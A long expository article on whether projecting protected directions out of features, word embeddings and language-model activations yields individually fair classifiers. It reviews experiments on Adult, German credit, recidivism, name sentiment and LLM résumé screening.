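Half of the night workers are women, and so are half of the day workers. The same is true of the public and private sectors. The best linear model of gender therefore gives both features zero weight, and there is nothing to project out. But a tree that splits on one feature and then on the other predicts gender perfectly. If the women in the dataset earn less than the men, the tree can predict lower incomes for them without using a gender column. Moving from the public to the private sector would then raise the prediction for a night worker and lower it for a day worker.

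In one of the Adult models, a combination of age, sex and capital losses was a proxy for marital status. Such combinations matter most for trees and neural networks, because a linear classifier could not use either pattern described here.

*Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends a related correction to neural networks and warns that making features orthogonal to a protected attribute does not make them statistically independent of it. In both examples, the features already have zero covariance with gender, so they contain no linear information about it, yet they determine gender completely.

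Enlarging the protected subspace to include the curved coordinate from the first example, or both features from the second, would remove the hidden gender information, but it would also remove everything else those features contribute to the task.

### Why a retrained classifier still uses the remainder

A classifier trained after the projection could learn to give no weight to whatever remains of the husband and wife coordinates, but ordinary training does not favour this. Training adjusts the classifier to fit the labels, and the remainder often improves the fit.

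In the three-feature example, what remains of the swap after projection is the same as a change of half a standard deviation in hours. If hours help predict income, a classifier that ignores the swap everywhere must therefore lose that information. This holds even if husbands and wives who work the same hours earn the same, because the projected records no longer contain hours as a separate feature.

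The remainder may also be useful because it predicts gender. In the Adult dataset, men are almost three times as likely as women to earn at least $50,000, so a nonlinear classifier that recovers some gender information from the projected records can use that information to fit the labels better.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) analyse this incentive mathematically in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*. They divide the directions that help predict the label into "shared" directions, which also help predict the protected attribute, and directions unrelated to that attribute. They start with only the unrelated directions and add the shared ones one at a time.

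Shi and colleagues prove that adding a shared direction never increases the expected squared error of the best possible predictor, and reduces it whenever the direction adds new information about the label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore tend to use any shared direction that projection leaves in the data. Without shared directions, the best predictor is statistically independent of the protected attribute, but adding them can make it dependent again.

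This can happen without historical discrimination in the labels. Vargo and colleagues built a dataset of 150 loan applicants with two features, a credit score and the percentage of nonwhite residents in the applicant's zip code. They drew all the applicants from the same distribution, then placed 125 in mostly white areas and 25 in mostly nonwhite areas. The rule linking the features to repayment in one group mirrored the rule in the other. Gradient-boosted trees trained on these data were very accurate but required a much higher credit score from applicants in areas with a medium or high percentage of nonwhite residents. Vargo and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data and the pressure for extra accuracy, not to a specific bias in the data.

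In the zip code example, projecting out the zip code feature would have solved the problem because creditworthiness had its own coordinate. When a useful feature and a protected attribute overlap, projection leaves a mixture of the two, and training for accuracy still leads the classifier to use it. Preventing this would require penalising the classifier for giving different outputs to the husband and wife versions of a record, which the standard loss function does not do.

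## Tests on income, credit and recidivism data

Two studies have measured how often the remainder left by projection changes a decision, which depends on the data and the classifier. In 2019, Yurochkin and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult income data with and without projection. In 2021, Vargo and colleagues made the same comparison with boosted decision trees, using Adult, a set of German credit records and the recidivism data published by ProPublica. Yurochkin and Sun co-wrote both papers. Each paper proposes an alternative to projection that trains the classifier to perform equally well on comparable records, and compares the two methods.

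### How spouse consistency is calculated

Both studies repeated each experiment ten times, training on a random 80% of the people and testing on the other 20%. Adult has 45,222 people without missing data, so each test set has about 9,000. Spouse consistency takes four steps:

1. Make two copies of the test set. In one, set everyone's husband coordinate to 1 and the other five relationship coordinates to 0. In the other, do the same with the wife coordinate.
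2. If the classifier works on projected records, project both copies.
3. Let the classifier predict an income class for every record in both copies.
4. Count the people who get the same class in both, and divide by the number of people in the test set.

The score doesn't reveal which version of a record did better. (The main text of the 2021 paper describes consistency as the frequency with which predictions change, but the formula in its appendix counts the predictions that stay the same.)

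The procedure alters everyone's record, including those of people who have never married, but leaves the separate gender and marital status columns unchanged. The altered copies therefore include never-married people listed as wives and women listed as husbands, so a record and its copy may not always describe comparable people. Both papers report a single score for the whole test set, which gives these records the same weight as those of real spouses.

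Vargo and colleagues chose this measure because it does not use the fair metric. A measure that did would have favoured both projection and their own method. Even so, the test is lenient on projection. The gender model puts comparatively large weights on husband and wife, so projection cancels part of the change that the test makes. It would cancel much less of a change to a correlated attribute that had little weight in the gender model.

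### Neural networks on the Adult data

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on batches with equal numbers of high and low earners. They treated gender and race as binary and projected out the three directions already listed for Adult. They also tested adversarial debiasing, a group fairness method that trains a classifier so that a second model cannot predict the protected attribute from its output.

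| Network | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Largest gender gap | Largest race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.829 | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.216 | 0.105 |
| Projection | 0.827 | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.192 | 0.086 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.815 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.789 | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.087 | 0.067 |

The proof of blindness guarantees the perfect gender-and-race score, so spouse consistency is the informative column. Projection made little difference to it. The baseline classified the husband and wife versions of a record differently for about 1,370 people in each test set, compared with about 1,190 with projection.

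Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the network could still get almost all the useful information in the original records from the projected ones. This fits the earlier argument that a retrained classifier will use whatever predictive information remains after projection.

The network trained for consistency did much better, with about 600 changes of class, but its balanced accuracy was four points below the baseline's. The paper does not compare the two methods at equal accuracy, so some of the gain may come from the network relying less on its inputs.

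Adversarial debiasing roughly halved the largest gender gap but had the lowest spouse consistency of the four. Yurochkin and colleagues say this illustrates that group fairness does not imply individual fairness.

### Boosted trees on the Adult data

Vargo and colleagues followed the same set-up with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. They added a comparison with reweighing, which weights the training examples so that the protected attribute appears statistically independent of the outcome.

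| Trees | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Largest gender gap | Largest race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.913 | 0.200 | 0.098 |
| Projection | 0.787 | 0.881 | 1.00 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| Reweighing | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.131 | 0.056 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.815 | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.146 | 0.083 |

With trees, projection lowered spouse consistency. The number of people whose predicted class depended on being listed as a husband or a wife roughly doubled, from about 520 to about 1,080 per test set. But the largest gender gap fell by 60%, so an engineer who checked only group gaps would have considered projection a clear success. Vargo and colleagues conclude from this result, in an appendix, that blindness "is not enough to produce an individually fair classifier".

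Balanced accuracy may have dropped from 0.844 to 0.787 because a tree splits on one coordinate at a time. Projection mixes the original features together, so a simple rule about working hours may now need many splits. A loss of information needed to predict income is a less likely explanation, because the neural network should then have lost accuracy too, and it lost almost none. The two studies may also have removed slightly different subspaces. The main text of the 2021 paper mentions models that predict gender and race, whereas its appendix lists the same three directions as the 2019 paper.

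One reason to be careful about the fall in spouse consistency is that the two sets of trees had different settings. Vargo and colleagues tuned each method separately for balanced accuracy, which gave trees of at most three levels for the baseline and eight for projection. Deeper trees can combine more conditions and thresholds, so they have more chances to separate a husband from a wife. The published tables contain no comparison at equal depth, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from projection and how much from the deeper trees.

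Another is the spread of the results. Across the ten splits, the standard deviation of spouse consistency was 0.079 with projection and 0.007 without it. Vargo and colleagues report only the average and the deviation, and very different sets of results could produce the same two numbers:

| Possible results in ten splits | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| nine scores of 0.906 and one of 0.656 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
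| five scores of 0.956 and five of 0.806 | 0.881 | 0.079 |

In the upper row, every projected classifier is less consistent than the average baseline, and one is far less consistent than the rest. In the lower row, half of them are more consistent than the baseline. In both cases, an engineer who projects the data once and trains one classifier cannot predict its consistency well from the average of 0.881.

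The instability may come from the thresholds described earlier. Projection leaves small differences between husbands and wives, and these change if the gender model's weights change slightly from one training set to the next. A tree may then find a useful threshold among them with one training set but not with another. Vargo and colleagues did not test this.

The rival method was about as consistent as ordinary trees on this measure, at 0.944 compared with 0.942. It did better than the baseline on the gender gap and on gender-and-race consistency, but it too lost some accuracy. Vargo and colleagues also used a more favourable search to choose its settings. They examined its results over ten splits and looked for settings with both high accuracy and high spouse consistency, but they tuned projection for balanced accuracy alone. They then tested both methods on new splits of the same data.

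That difference in tuning probably does not explain the whole result. In the plots Vargo and colleagues used to choose the settings, their method's spouse consistency never fell below 94%, whichever of four fairness measures they optimised. Projection never reached high accuracy with any settings they tried. They also compared the methods at matched levels of accuracy, choosing the settings with the smallest gender gap at each level. Their method had similar gender gaps to projection and better spouse consistency at every level.

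### German credit

The German credit data describe 1,000 people, and a classifier must label each as a good or bad credit risk. Vargo and colleagues treated age as the protected attribute because US law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on it. They projected out the age column and the coefficients of the age regression.

For the consistency test, they altered personal status, a feature that combines gender with marital status in categories such as "male, single" and "male, divorced or separated". They made one copy of the test set for each category and counted a person as consistent only if the classifier assigned the same class in every copy. They could not run an equivalent test on age because it is a number rather than a category.

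Personal status helps predict age. In the regression, the average coefficient was 0.26 for divorced or separated men and −0.25 for married or widowed men, so changing a man's status from divorced to married lowers his predicted age by about half a standard deviation. As on Adult, projection removes a direction that already includes the attribute the test alters.

| Trees | Balanced accuracy | Status consistency | Largest age gap |
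|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.723 ± 0.019 | 0.920 ± 0.022 | 0.310 ± 0.159 |
| Projection | 0.698 ± 0.024 | 0.960 ± 0.029 | 0.188 ± 0.086 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.974 ± 0.025 | 0.185 ± 0.055 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the ten splits, and the age gap compares people under 25 with everyone else.

Here projection halved the share of people whose class depended on their status, from 8% to 4% (from 16 people to 8 in a test set of 200). Part of the improvement may again come from the tuning, because the projected model penalized the size of each tree's output twice as strongly, and smaller outputs make sudden jumps in the score less likely.

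This dataset offers only thin evidence for Vargo and colleagues' conclusion that projection is less effective than their method at improving individual fairness. The consistency scores, 0.960 and 0.974, differ by about three people per test set, which is half of either method's standard deviation. The largest age gaps, 0.188 and 0.185, are practically the same. The only other difference that favours their method is a small one in balanced accuracy, which is also within the spread.

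### Recidivism

The recidivism experiment used data on 5,278 defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. The seven features included gender, race, age group and the number of earlier offences. Vargo and colleagues treated race and gender as protected, and reported ordinary accuracy.

| Trees | Accuracy | Gender consistency | Race consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.677 | 0.944 | 0.981 |
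| Projection | 0.671 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Reweighing | 0.666 | 0.788 | 0.813 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.652 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Projection appeared to make the classifier less consistent when a defendant's gender changed, which should be impossible given the protected directions in the paper's appendix. The appendix lists three: the gender column, the race column, and the weights of a model that predicts race from the other features. If the gender column is one of the directions, the projected classifier is blind to it, so its gender consistency must be 1.000, the same as its score for race.

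Vargo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but either of two mistakes would produce it. The code may have removed only the race column and the race model's weights, leaving gender in the data. Or it may have subtracted the component along each direction without first making the directions perpendicular to each other.

A small example shows how the mistake with the directions would affect gender but not race. Let the coordinates be gender, race and earlier offences, and let the race model's weights be w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The race coordinate of w is zero because the model predicts race without using it, but gender is one of its inputs. Changing a defendant's gender moves the record by (1, 0, 0). The component of this change along the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), and its component along w is 0.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.36, 0, 0.48). Subtracting both from the change gives

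(1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) − (0.36, 0, 0.48) = (−0.36, 0, −0.48).

The classifier would therefore treat a change of gender partly as a change in earlier offences. A change of race, (0, 1, 0), has no component along w or the gender direction, so the projection would still remove it completely. This matches the published pattern of perfect race consistency and imperfect gender consistency.

The same mistake on Adult would have let race affect the decision, because the model there predicted gender from inputs that included race. But the projected trees had perfect gender-and-race consistency on Adult, so the mistake would have to be only in the recidivism code. Both explanations are guesses.

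Whatever the cause, the figure of 0.874 is not evidence about classifiers that are blind to gender. A correct run would not have helped answer the main question either, because both tests on these data alter the protected attributes themselves. Correct projection would have scored 1.000 on both tests and shown nothing about correlated attributes.

The main text swaps this experiment's columns for the largest group gap and the root-mean-square gap. The error is clear because a root-mean-square cannot exceed the largest value, and the appendix has the columns in the right order. Projection reduced the largest gender gap from 0.223 to 0.189 and the largest race gap from 0.258 to 0.230, much smaller reductions than with trees on Adult.

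### Could the changes be due to chance?

Yurochkin and colleagues give standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average. Vargo and colleagues instead give standard deviations in their appendix tables, which measure how much the ten results differ from one another. Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of ten gives a standard error. Combining the standard errors for the baseline and projected classifiers then gives a rough standard error for the change.

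| Experiment | Altered attribute | Change in consistency with projection | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, network | husband or wife | +0.020 | 0.009 |
| Adult, trees | husband or wife | −0.061 | 0.025 |
| German credit, trees | personal status | +0.040 | 0.012 |
| Recidivism, trees | gender | −0.070 | 0.014 |

All four changes are more than two standard errors from zero, which by the usual rule of thumb makes them unlikely to be due to chance. However, the standard errors are valid only if the ten runs are independent, and they are not, because the splits all come from the same dataset and any two training sets share about 80% of their records. A common correction for overlapping splits would multiply the errors by about 1.9. Only the recidivism result, which should be impossible, would then remain more than two standard errors from zero.

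The true uncertainty could also be smaller. In the network experiment and on German credit, every method used the same ten splits, so comparing the methods split by split would cancel some of the noise. That comparison requires the results for each split, but the papers publish only averages.

Projection may therefore make a classifier somewhat more or somewhat less consistent, depending on the data, the type of model and its settings. There is much stronger evidence that blindness does not guarantee consistency. On Adult, the projected classifiers gave 12% to 13% of people a different class when only "husband" and "wife" were swapped. Even one such change would disprove a guarantee, and each is also a violation of individual fairness if one accepts that the two versions of the record are comparable.

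Model type also affected spouse consistency more than projection did. Trees trained without any fairness modification scored 0.942, compared with 0.868 for the projected network.

### Later tests

In 2021, researchers tested projection without choosing an attribute to alter. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, describe an audit that searches for the changes to which a classifier is most sensitive. It works as follows:

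1. Take a test record and calculate the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true answer.
2. Move the record in small steps that increase the loss, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point under the fair metric.
3. Divide the loss at the end by the loss at the start.
4. Average this ratio over the test records, and reject the classifier as unfair if the average exceeds 1.25 by more than chance would explain.

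For example, if the classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.80 for the original record and 0.70 for the altered one, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.36 and the ratio is 1.6. The limit of 1.25 is adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

Maity and colleagues applied the audit to classifiers trained on the Adult dataset. Synced (2021), a news site about AI, reported that the baseline violated individual fairness and that the classifier that used projection did better but still failed the test. The classifier trained for consistency passed.

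If the audit's fair metric ignores the same directions that projection removes, a projected classifier that fails the audit must have responded too strongly to small movements outside the protected subspace. Projection makes the classifier ignore movement within that subspace, but does not make it smooth in the remaining directions.

This result is not independent of the earlier ones, since Yurochkin and Sun also co-wrote this paper. The winning classifier also had an advantage, because its training uses nearly the same search for damaging changes as the audit. Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because the search can miss violations, as Maity and colleagues acknowledge.

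Mukherjee and colleagues found a related effect on Adult in 2020, using a fair metric learned from pairs of comparable people. They trained classifiers for consistency under this metric, with and without the gender column. Discarding the column improved gender-and-race consistency but worsened spouse consistency. A natural explanation is that, without the gender column, the classifier relied more on whether someone was a husband or a wife, though the experiment did not test this directly.

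No independent team appears to have repeated the comparisons of 2019 and 2021, but the same data remain in use. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026), which adjusts the weights of training examples instead of their features, uses Adult, German credit and the recidivism data as its three benchmarks. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, as *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) notes, so its patterns of marriage, work and pay are more than thirty years old.

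Newer work often measures gaps between groups instead of individual fairness. *Projected Boosting* reports accuracy and group gaps. Shi and colleagues tested their projection method on Adult and a dataset of bank customers, with 20 repetitions, and report that it substantially reduced group disparities at competitive accuracy. The trees on Adult also had smaller group gaps after projection, but their spouse consistency fell.

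The most useful recent test is in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) by Zhao and Ng, who are not part of the earlier research group. They project the data before training every classifier, then add a penalty when a person's prediction differs from the weighted average for similar people. Setting the penalty to zero gives a classifier that uses projection alone.

Their protected directions come from the average record of each protected group. With two groups, the projection removes the direction from one average to the other, so the groups then have the same average on every coordinate. They call two people comparable if their projected and rescaled records are within a fixed distance of each other, and calculate how much the predicted probabilities differ within each such pair.

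| Data | Average difference, projection alone | Average difference, strongest penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.262 | 0.197 | 25% |
| Recidivism | 0.280 | 0.089 | 68% |

With projection alone, comparable people in Adult received probabilities that differed by 26 percentage points on average. This figure overstates the unfairness because "comparable" is defined broadly. The distance used to define it covers between 5% and 10% of all pairs of people in the dataset, and many of those pairs presumably differ in ways that matter for income. Some difference in their probabilities is legitimate, but the table does not show how much.

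The reductions are more informative than the levels because they show that ordinary training on projected data leaves differences that a penalty can remove. Removing them need not reduce accuracy. On each dataset, at least one classifier trained with a penalty did better than projection alone on either these differences or how well it ranked people, and at least as well on the other. Spouse consistency on Adult also generally rose as the penalty grew.

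Zhao and Ng used a single random split of each dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also did not train a classifier on unprojected records, so their results cannot show whether projection made the predictions more consistent or less.

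## Tests on names and word embeddings

Words don't come with a gender column, as census records do, so to apply projection to text, researchers look for protected directions in a word embedding. An embedding gives each word a vector of, for example, 300 numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large collection of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

Differences between the vectors often match relationships between words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

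### Removing a gender direction from words

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to break the link between gender and programming while keeping the link between gender and words like "queen". Their method, hard debiasing, starts with vectors of length 1 and has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Subtract one vector from the other in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and take the direction g along which these differences are largest overall.
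2. Neutralise. For every word that should be gender-neutral, replace its vector w with w − (w · g)g and rescale the result to length 1. This is projection with a single protected direction.
3. Equalise. For chosen pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", average the two vectors and remove the average's component along g, which leaves a vector ν. The two words become ν + cg and ν − cg, where c = √(1 − ‖ν‖²) makes their length 1 again.

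An invented example shows why the third step, equalising, is necessary. Let the gender direction g be (1, 0, 0), "grandmother" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and suppose neutralising has moved "babysit" to (0, 1, 0). The similarity of two words is their dot product, so "babysit" has a similarity of 0.8 to "grandmother" and 0 to "grandfather". These similarities differ even though "babysit" has no gender component left, because the two grandparent words also differ in directions other than g. Equalising moves them to (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), which gives "babysit" a similarity of 0.4 to both.

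Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a linear classifier to find more. They ended up with 6,449 gender-specific words out of three million words and phrases, and treated the rest as neutral.

The debiasing method worked as designed. When crowd workers rated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" generated from the embedding, a majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of them before debiasing and 6% after. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

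Unlike full projection, hard debiasing leaves the gender component in words such as "he" and "she", so a classifier trained on the debiased vectors can still respond to gender.

### Sentiment scores for names

Yurochkin and colleagues tested both methods on a task where every name should get the same score. They trained a neural network to separate positive words, such as "smart", from negative ones, such as "anxiety", using 300-dimensional embeddings. It classified 95% of the test words correctly. They used it to score 94 names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans. A name is neither good nor bad, so they set the fair distance between any two names to zero.

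The race gap is the average score of the white names minus that of the African-American names, and the gender gap compares female and male names in the same way. To test whether any improvement extended beyond names, a third comparison used the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", each represented by the average of its word vectors.

The projection used the 50 protected directions learned from the list of New York baby names. The list had about 11,000 names but included only 32 of the 94 test names.

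| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Hard debiasing | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training, ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Trained for consistency | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Trained for consistency, subspace from the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

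The gaps are in log-odds, the same scale as the logistic regression scores in the husband-and-wife example. A gap of 7.01 means the odds of a positive label are typically about 1,100 times as high for a white name as for an African-American one. If the two averages were equally far above and below even odds, they would correspond to probabilities of 97% and 3%. On the same assumption, the gap of 1.00 with projection would correspond to 62% and 38%, and the gap of 0.30 with consistency training to 54% and 46%.

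Projection removed most of each gap: 86% for race, 64% for gender and 59% for cuisine. It worked much better here than for spouses in the Adult data, but it still did not make the classifier individually fair. The odds of a positive label remained about seven times as high for a typical female name as for a typical male one. The size of the remaining race gap is uncertain, at 1.00 ± 0.56 over ten runs, but the other two remaining gaps are more than three times their ± margins.

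Hard debiasing did little to reduce racial bias, as expected, because it is designed to find a gender direction. The comparison with projection is somewhat unfair, because projection used 50 directions learned specifically from names.

The robust training in the third row used no information about names. It trained the network to keep its output stable under small changes to the input in any direction. Its gender and cuisine gaps were somewhat smaller than those with projection, although the margins overlap. This suggests that the gaps remaining after projection are partly due to the network's lack of smoothness.

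### When the test names define the subspace

An engineer could make all three name-related problems disappear from the test by using the 94 test names themselves as protected directions. If A is their span, every test name n lies in A, so

Pn = 0 and h(n) = f(Pn) = f(0).

Every test name becomes the zero vector, so any classifier f gives all of them the same score. The race and gender gaps are zero, and so is the difference in score between any two names on the list.

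The proof does not cover a word u outside A. Its projection Pu is generally not zero, and f may give it any score. In a 300-dimensional space, a vector unrelated to a 94-dimensional subspace keeps about 83% of its length on average after that subspace is projected out. An unlisted name would probably keep less, because names have similar embeddings, but it would still keep some.

The same applies to the restaurant sentences. They differ in one word out of five, so after projection the difference between them is

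P(Italian − Mexican) / 5.

This is zero only if the difference between the two cuisine words happens to lie in the span of the names.

Listing more names does not solve the problem. A few hundred names, if varied enough, would span all 300 dimensions, and projection would turn every word's vector into zero, including those for "smart" and "anxiety". Projecting out only the 50 strongest directions avoids this, but it leaves part of the vector even for the listed names.

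Yurochkin and colleagues do not report results for projecting out the subspace built from the 94 names, but they did train a network for consistency with it (last row of the table). Its race and gender gaps were the smallest of all. They were not zero because consistency training discourages differences in output without deleting anything from the input. However, its cuisine gap was 1.11, almost five times the 0.23 achieved with directions from the baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting" and warn that overly specific expert knowledge may not generalise. A fairness test that reuses the words the engineer built the subspace from would miss this problem.

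### Recovering gender from debiased words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information hard debiasing leaves in supposedly neutral words. They removed inherently gendered words such as "mother" from the vocabulary and labelled each remaining word male or female by its component along the gender direction in the original vectors. They then tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors.

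In one experiment, they used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the labels. In another, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both experiments on a different kind of embedding, which is trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate that can then be dropped.

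| Test | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | Dropped coordinate: ordinary embedding | Dropped coordinate: debiased embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. The words also kept many of their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original gender component and its number of male neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

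Neighbourhoods survive because removing g barely changes the dot product of two words with small components along g. For words w and v, the change is (w · g)(v · g). Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words had an average absolute component of 0.08 along g. For two words with components of that size, the dot product changes by only 0.0064, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect is greater for strongly gendered words that otherwise have little in common. By their measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and debiasing moved the two words apart.

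Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". Some of the association they recovered may reflect subject matter. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could largely separate them by distinguishing sport from clothing and childcare. If so, subject matter is correlated with gender, and deleting it would delete much of what the words mean. Their experiments show that a classifier could use gender, but they did not test whether one would do so when making decisions about people.

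### A classifier trained on debiased words

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested such vectors in a classifier. They used about 397,000 online biographies and trained a neural network to assign each to one of 28 occupations. They calculated the group gap between men and women for each occupation and averaged the gaps. They also trained a second model to predict a person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

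| Word vectors | Accuracy | Average group gap | Accuracy of gender prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Projection of every word | 0.815 | 0.103 | not reported |
| Equalising only | 0.817 | 0.080 | not reported |
| Projection of every word, then equalising | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

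Hard debiasing made the group gap about 30% larger. Prost and colleagues explain that it keeps the clear gender signal from words such as "he" and "she" but removes the noise that normally obscures it. That noise comes from the small, varied gender components of neutral words, which make up about 95% of the words in a biography.

Projecting every word, including "he" and "she", should remove that signal too, but the gap was still larger than with the original vectors. Prost and colleagues suspect that projection does not deal properly with explicitly gendered words. This is probably because "he" and "she" differ in more than the gender direction, so they can still be told apart after projection, like the husbands and wives in the grandparents example. Equalising removes the remaining difference by giving both words the same vector, and combining it with projection produced the smallest gap.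 But equalising works only for words on a list. Prost and colleagues give no margins of error, so the increase from 0.091 to 0.103 may be noise.

Gender could still be predicted from the combination with 66% accuracy, but much of that accuracy may be unavoidable. Given the numbers of men and women in each occupation, someone who knew only a person's true occupation could guess their gender correctly about 63% of the time. Any summary that identifies nurses and surgeons well will therefore reveal something about gender.

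### What later tests on text models found

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi's *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) supports these results. They removed increasing numbers of gender directions from three popular word embeddings. After the first removal, neutral words had almost no component along the gender direction, which is nearly true by definition. But bias on a test of associations, such as male names with career words and female names with family words, fell slowly and irregularly. Removing each further direction also distorted the vectors more.

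Current language models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) points out that the early methods apply one fixed change to every word, so they cannot separate a stereotype from gender information that the sentence needs, such as a particular person's gender. Projection is still used, and the software package described in *FairLangProc* (2025) offers it for the internal vectors of language models, usually with a single direction.

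Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, identified protected directions without a word list or any record of protected attributes. Their models predicted whether an answer on the question site Stack Exchange was helpful. They removed the directions in each answer's vector that varied most with the writer's self-description in their profile. In many settings this reduced differences between groups, although it could also reduce accuracy. It sometimes reduced the differences more than using the writers' recorded attributes did, possibly because a profile contains correlated attributes, such as job titles, that a single label for gender or country leaves out.

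Names still affect some language models, though not always to the disadvantage of Black-coded names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models screen résumés with different names. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 percentage points.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that Google's small Gemma 2B model was biased towards white and Asian names, and tried to remove the bias by projection. They searched the model's 2,048-dimensional internal vectors for a 500-dimensional subspace that encoded the race suggested by an applicant's name. Their bias score compares decisions on the same qualifications under names of four races, so it is closer to individual fairness than a group gap is.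 The score is 0 if the decision never depends on the name and 50 if two races are always accepted and two always rejected.

| Task | Subspace learned from | Bias score before and after projection | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | same task | 13.54 → 2.60 | 55% → 63% |
| Hiring | same task | 8.55 → 0.00 | 64% → 0% |
| Hiring | admissions | 7.28 → 12.22 | 66% → 10% |
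| Admissions, profile as a list | admissions, profile as prose | 9.50 → 0.00 | 41% → 0% |
| Admissions, race stated | admissions, race only implied by name | 22.32 → 28.91 | 54% → 52% |

Only the first row shows a success. The two perfect scores come from a model that rejected everyone. In the last row, the subspace learned from names did not cover race when the profile explicitly included it.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, Nguyen and Tan did not retrain the model after projection, so its later layers received vectors unlike those in training. Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace also made the model reject everyone in the first two tasks. Replacing the race component with its average instead of zero worked more reliably, reducing the bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring, with little change in acceptance rates. But Nguyen and Tan edited the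 vectors at only one layer and one position in the text, so later layers could still pick up race from the name itself.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks give the best evidence for removing directions. They edited the internal vectors at every layer and position of four models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For race and gender, they took the direction between the average vectors of two groups and set every vector's component along it to the midpoint between the groups. This projects out the direction and then adds the same constant for everyone. In early trials, plain projection had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

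With realistic details about the employer in the prompt, the unedited models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points across the study. After the edit, the differences were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or at a mainly white one, such as Georgetown University. The edit greatly reduced the resulting bias, even though the race directions had been learned from synthetic examples that did not use this cue.

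This is the kind of generalisation that failed with word lists. Plausibly, a large model turns different cues, such as a name or a college, into one internal estimate of race, and the edit removes that estimate before it can affect the decision. In the Adult data, by contrast, the husband and wife coordinates reach the classifier directly. The result still falls short of individual fairness because, as in the earlier loan example, nearly equal rates for two groups can hide unequal decisions that cancel out.

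## Which correlated attributes a fair classifier should ignore

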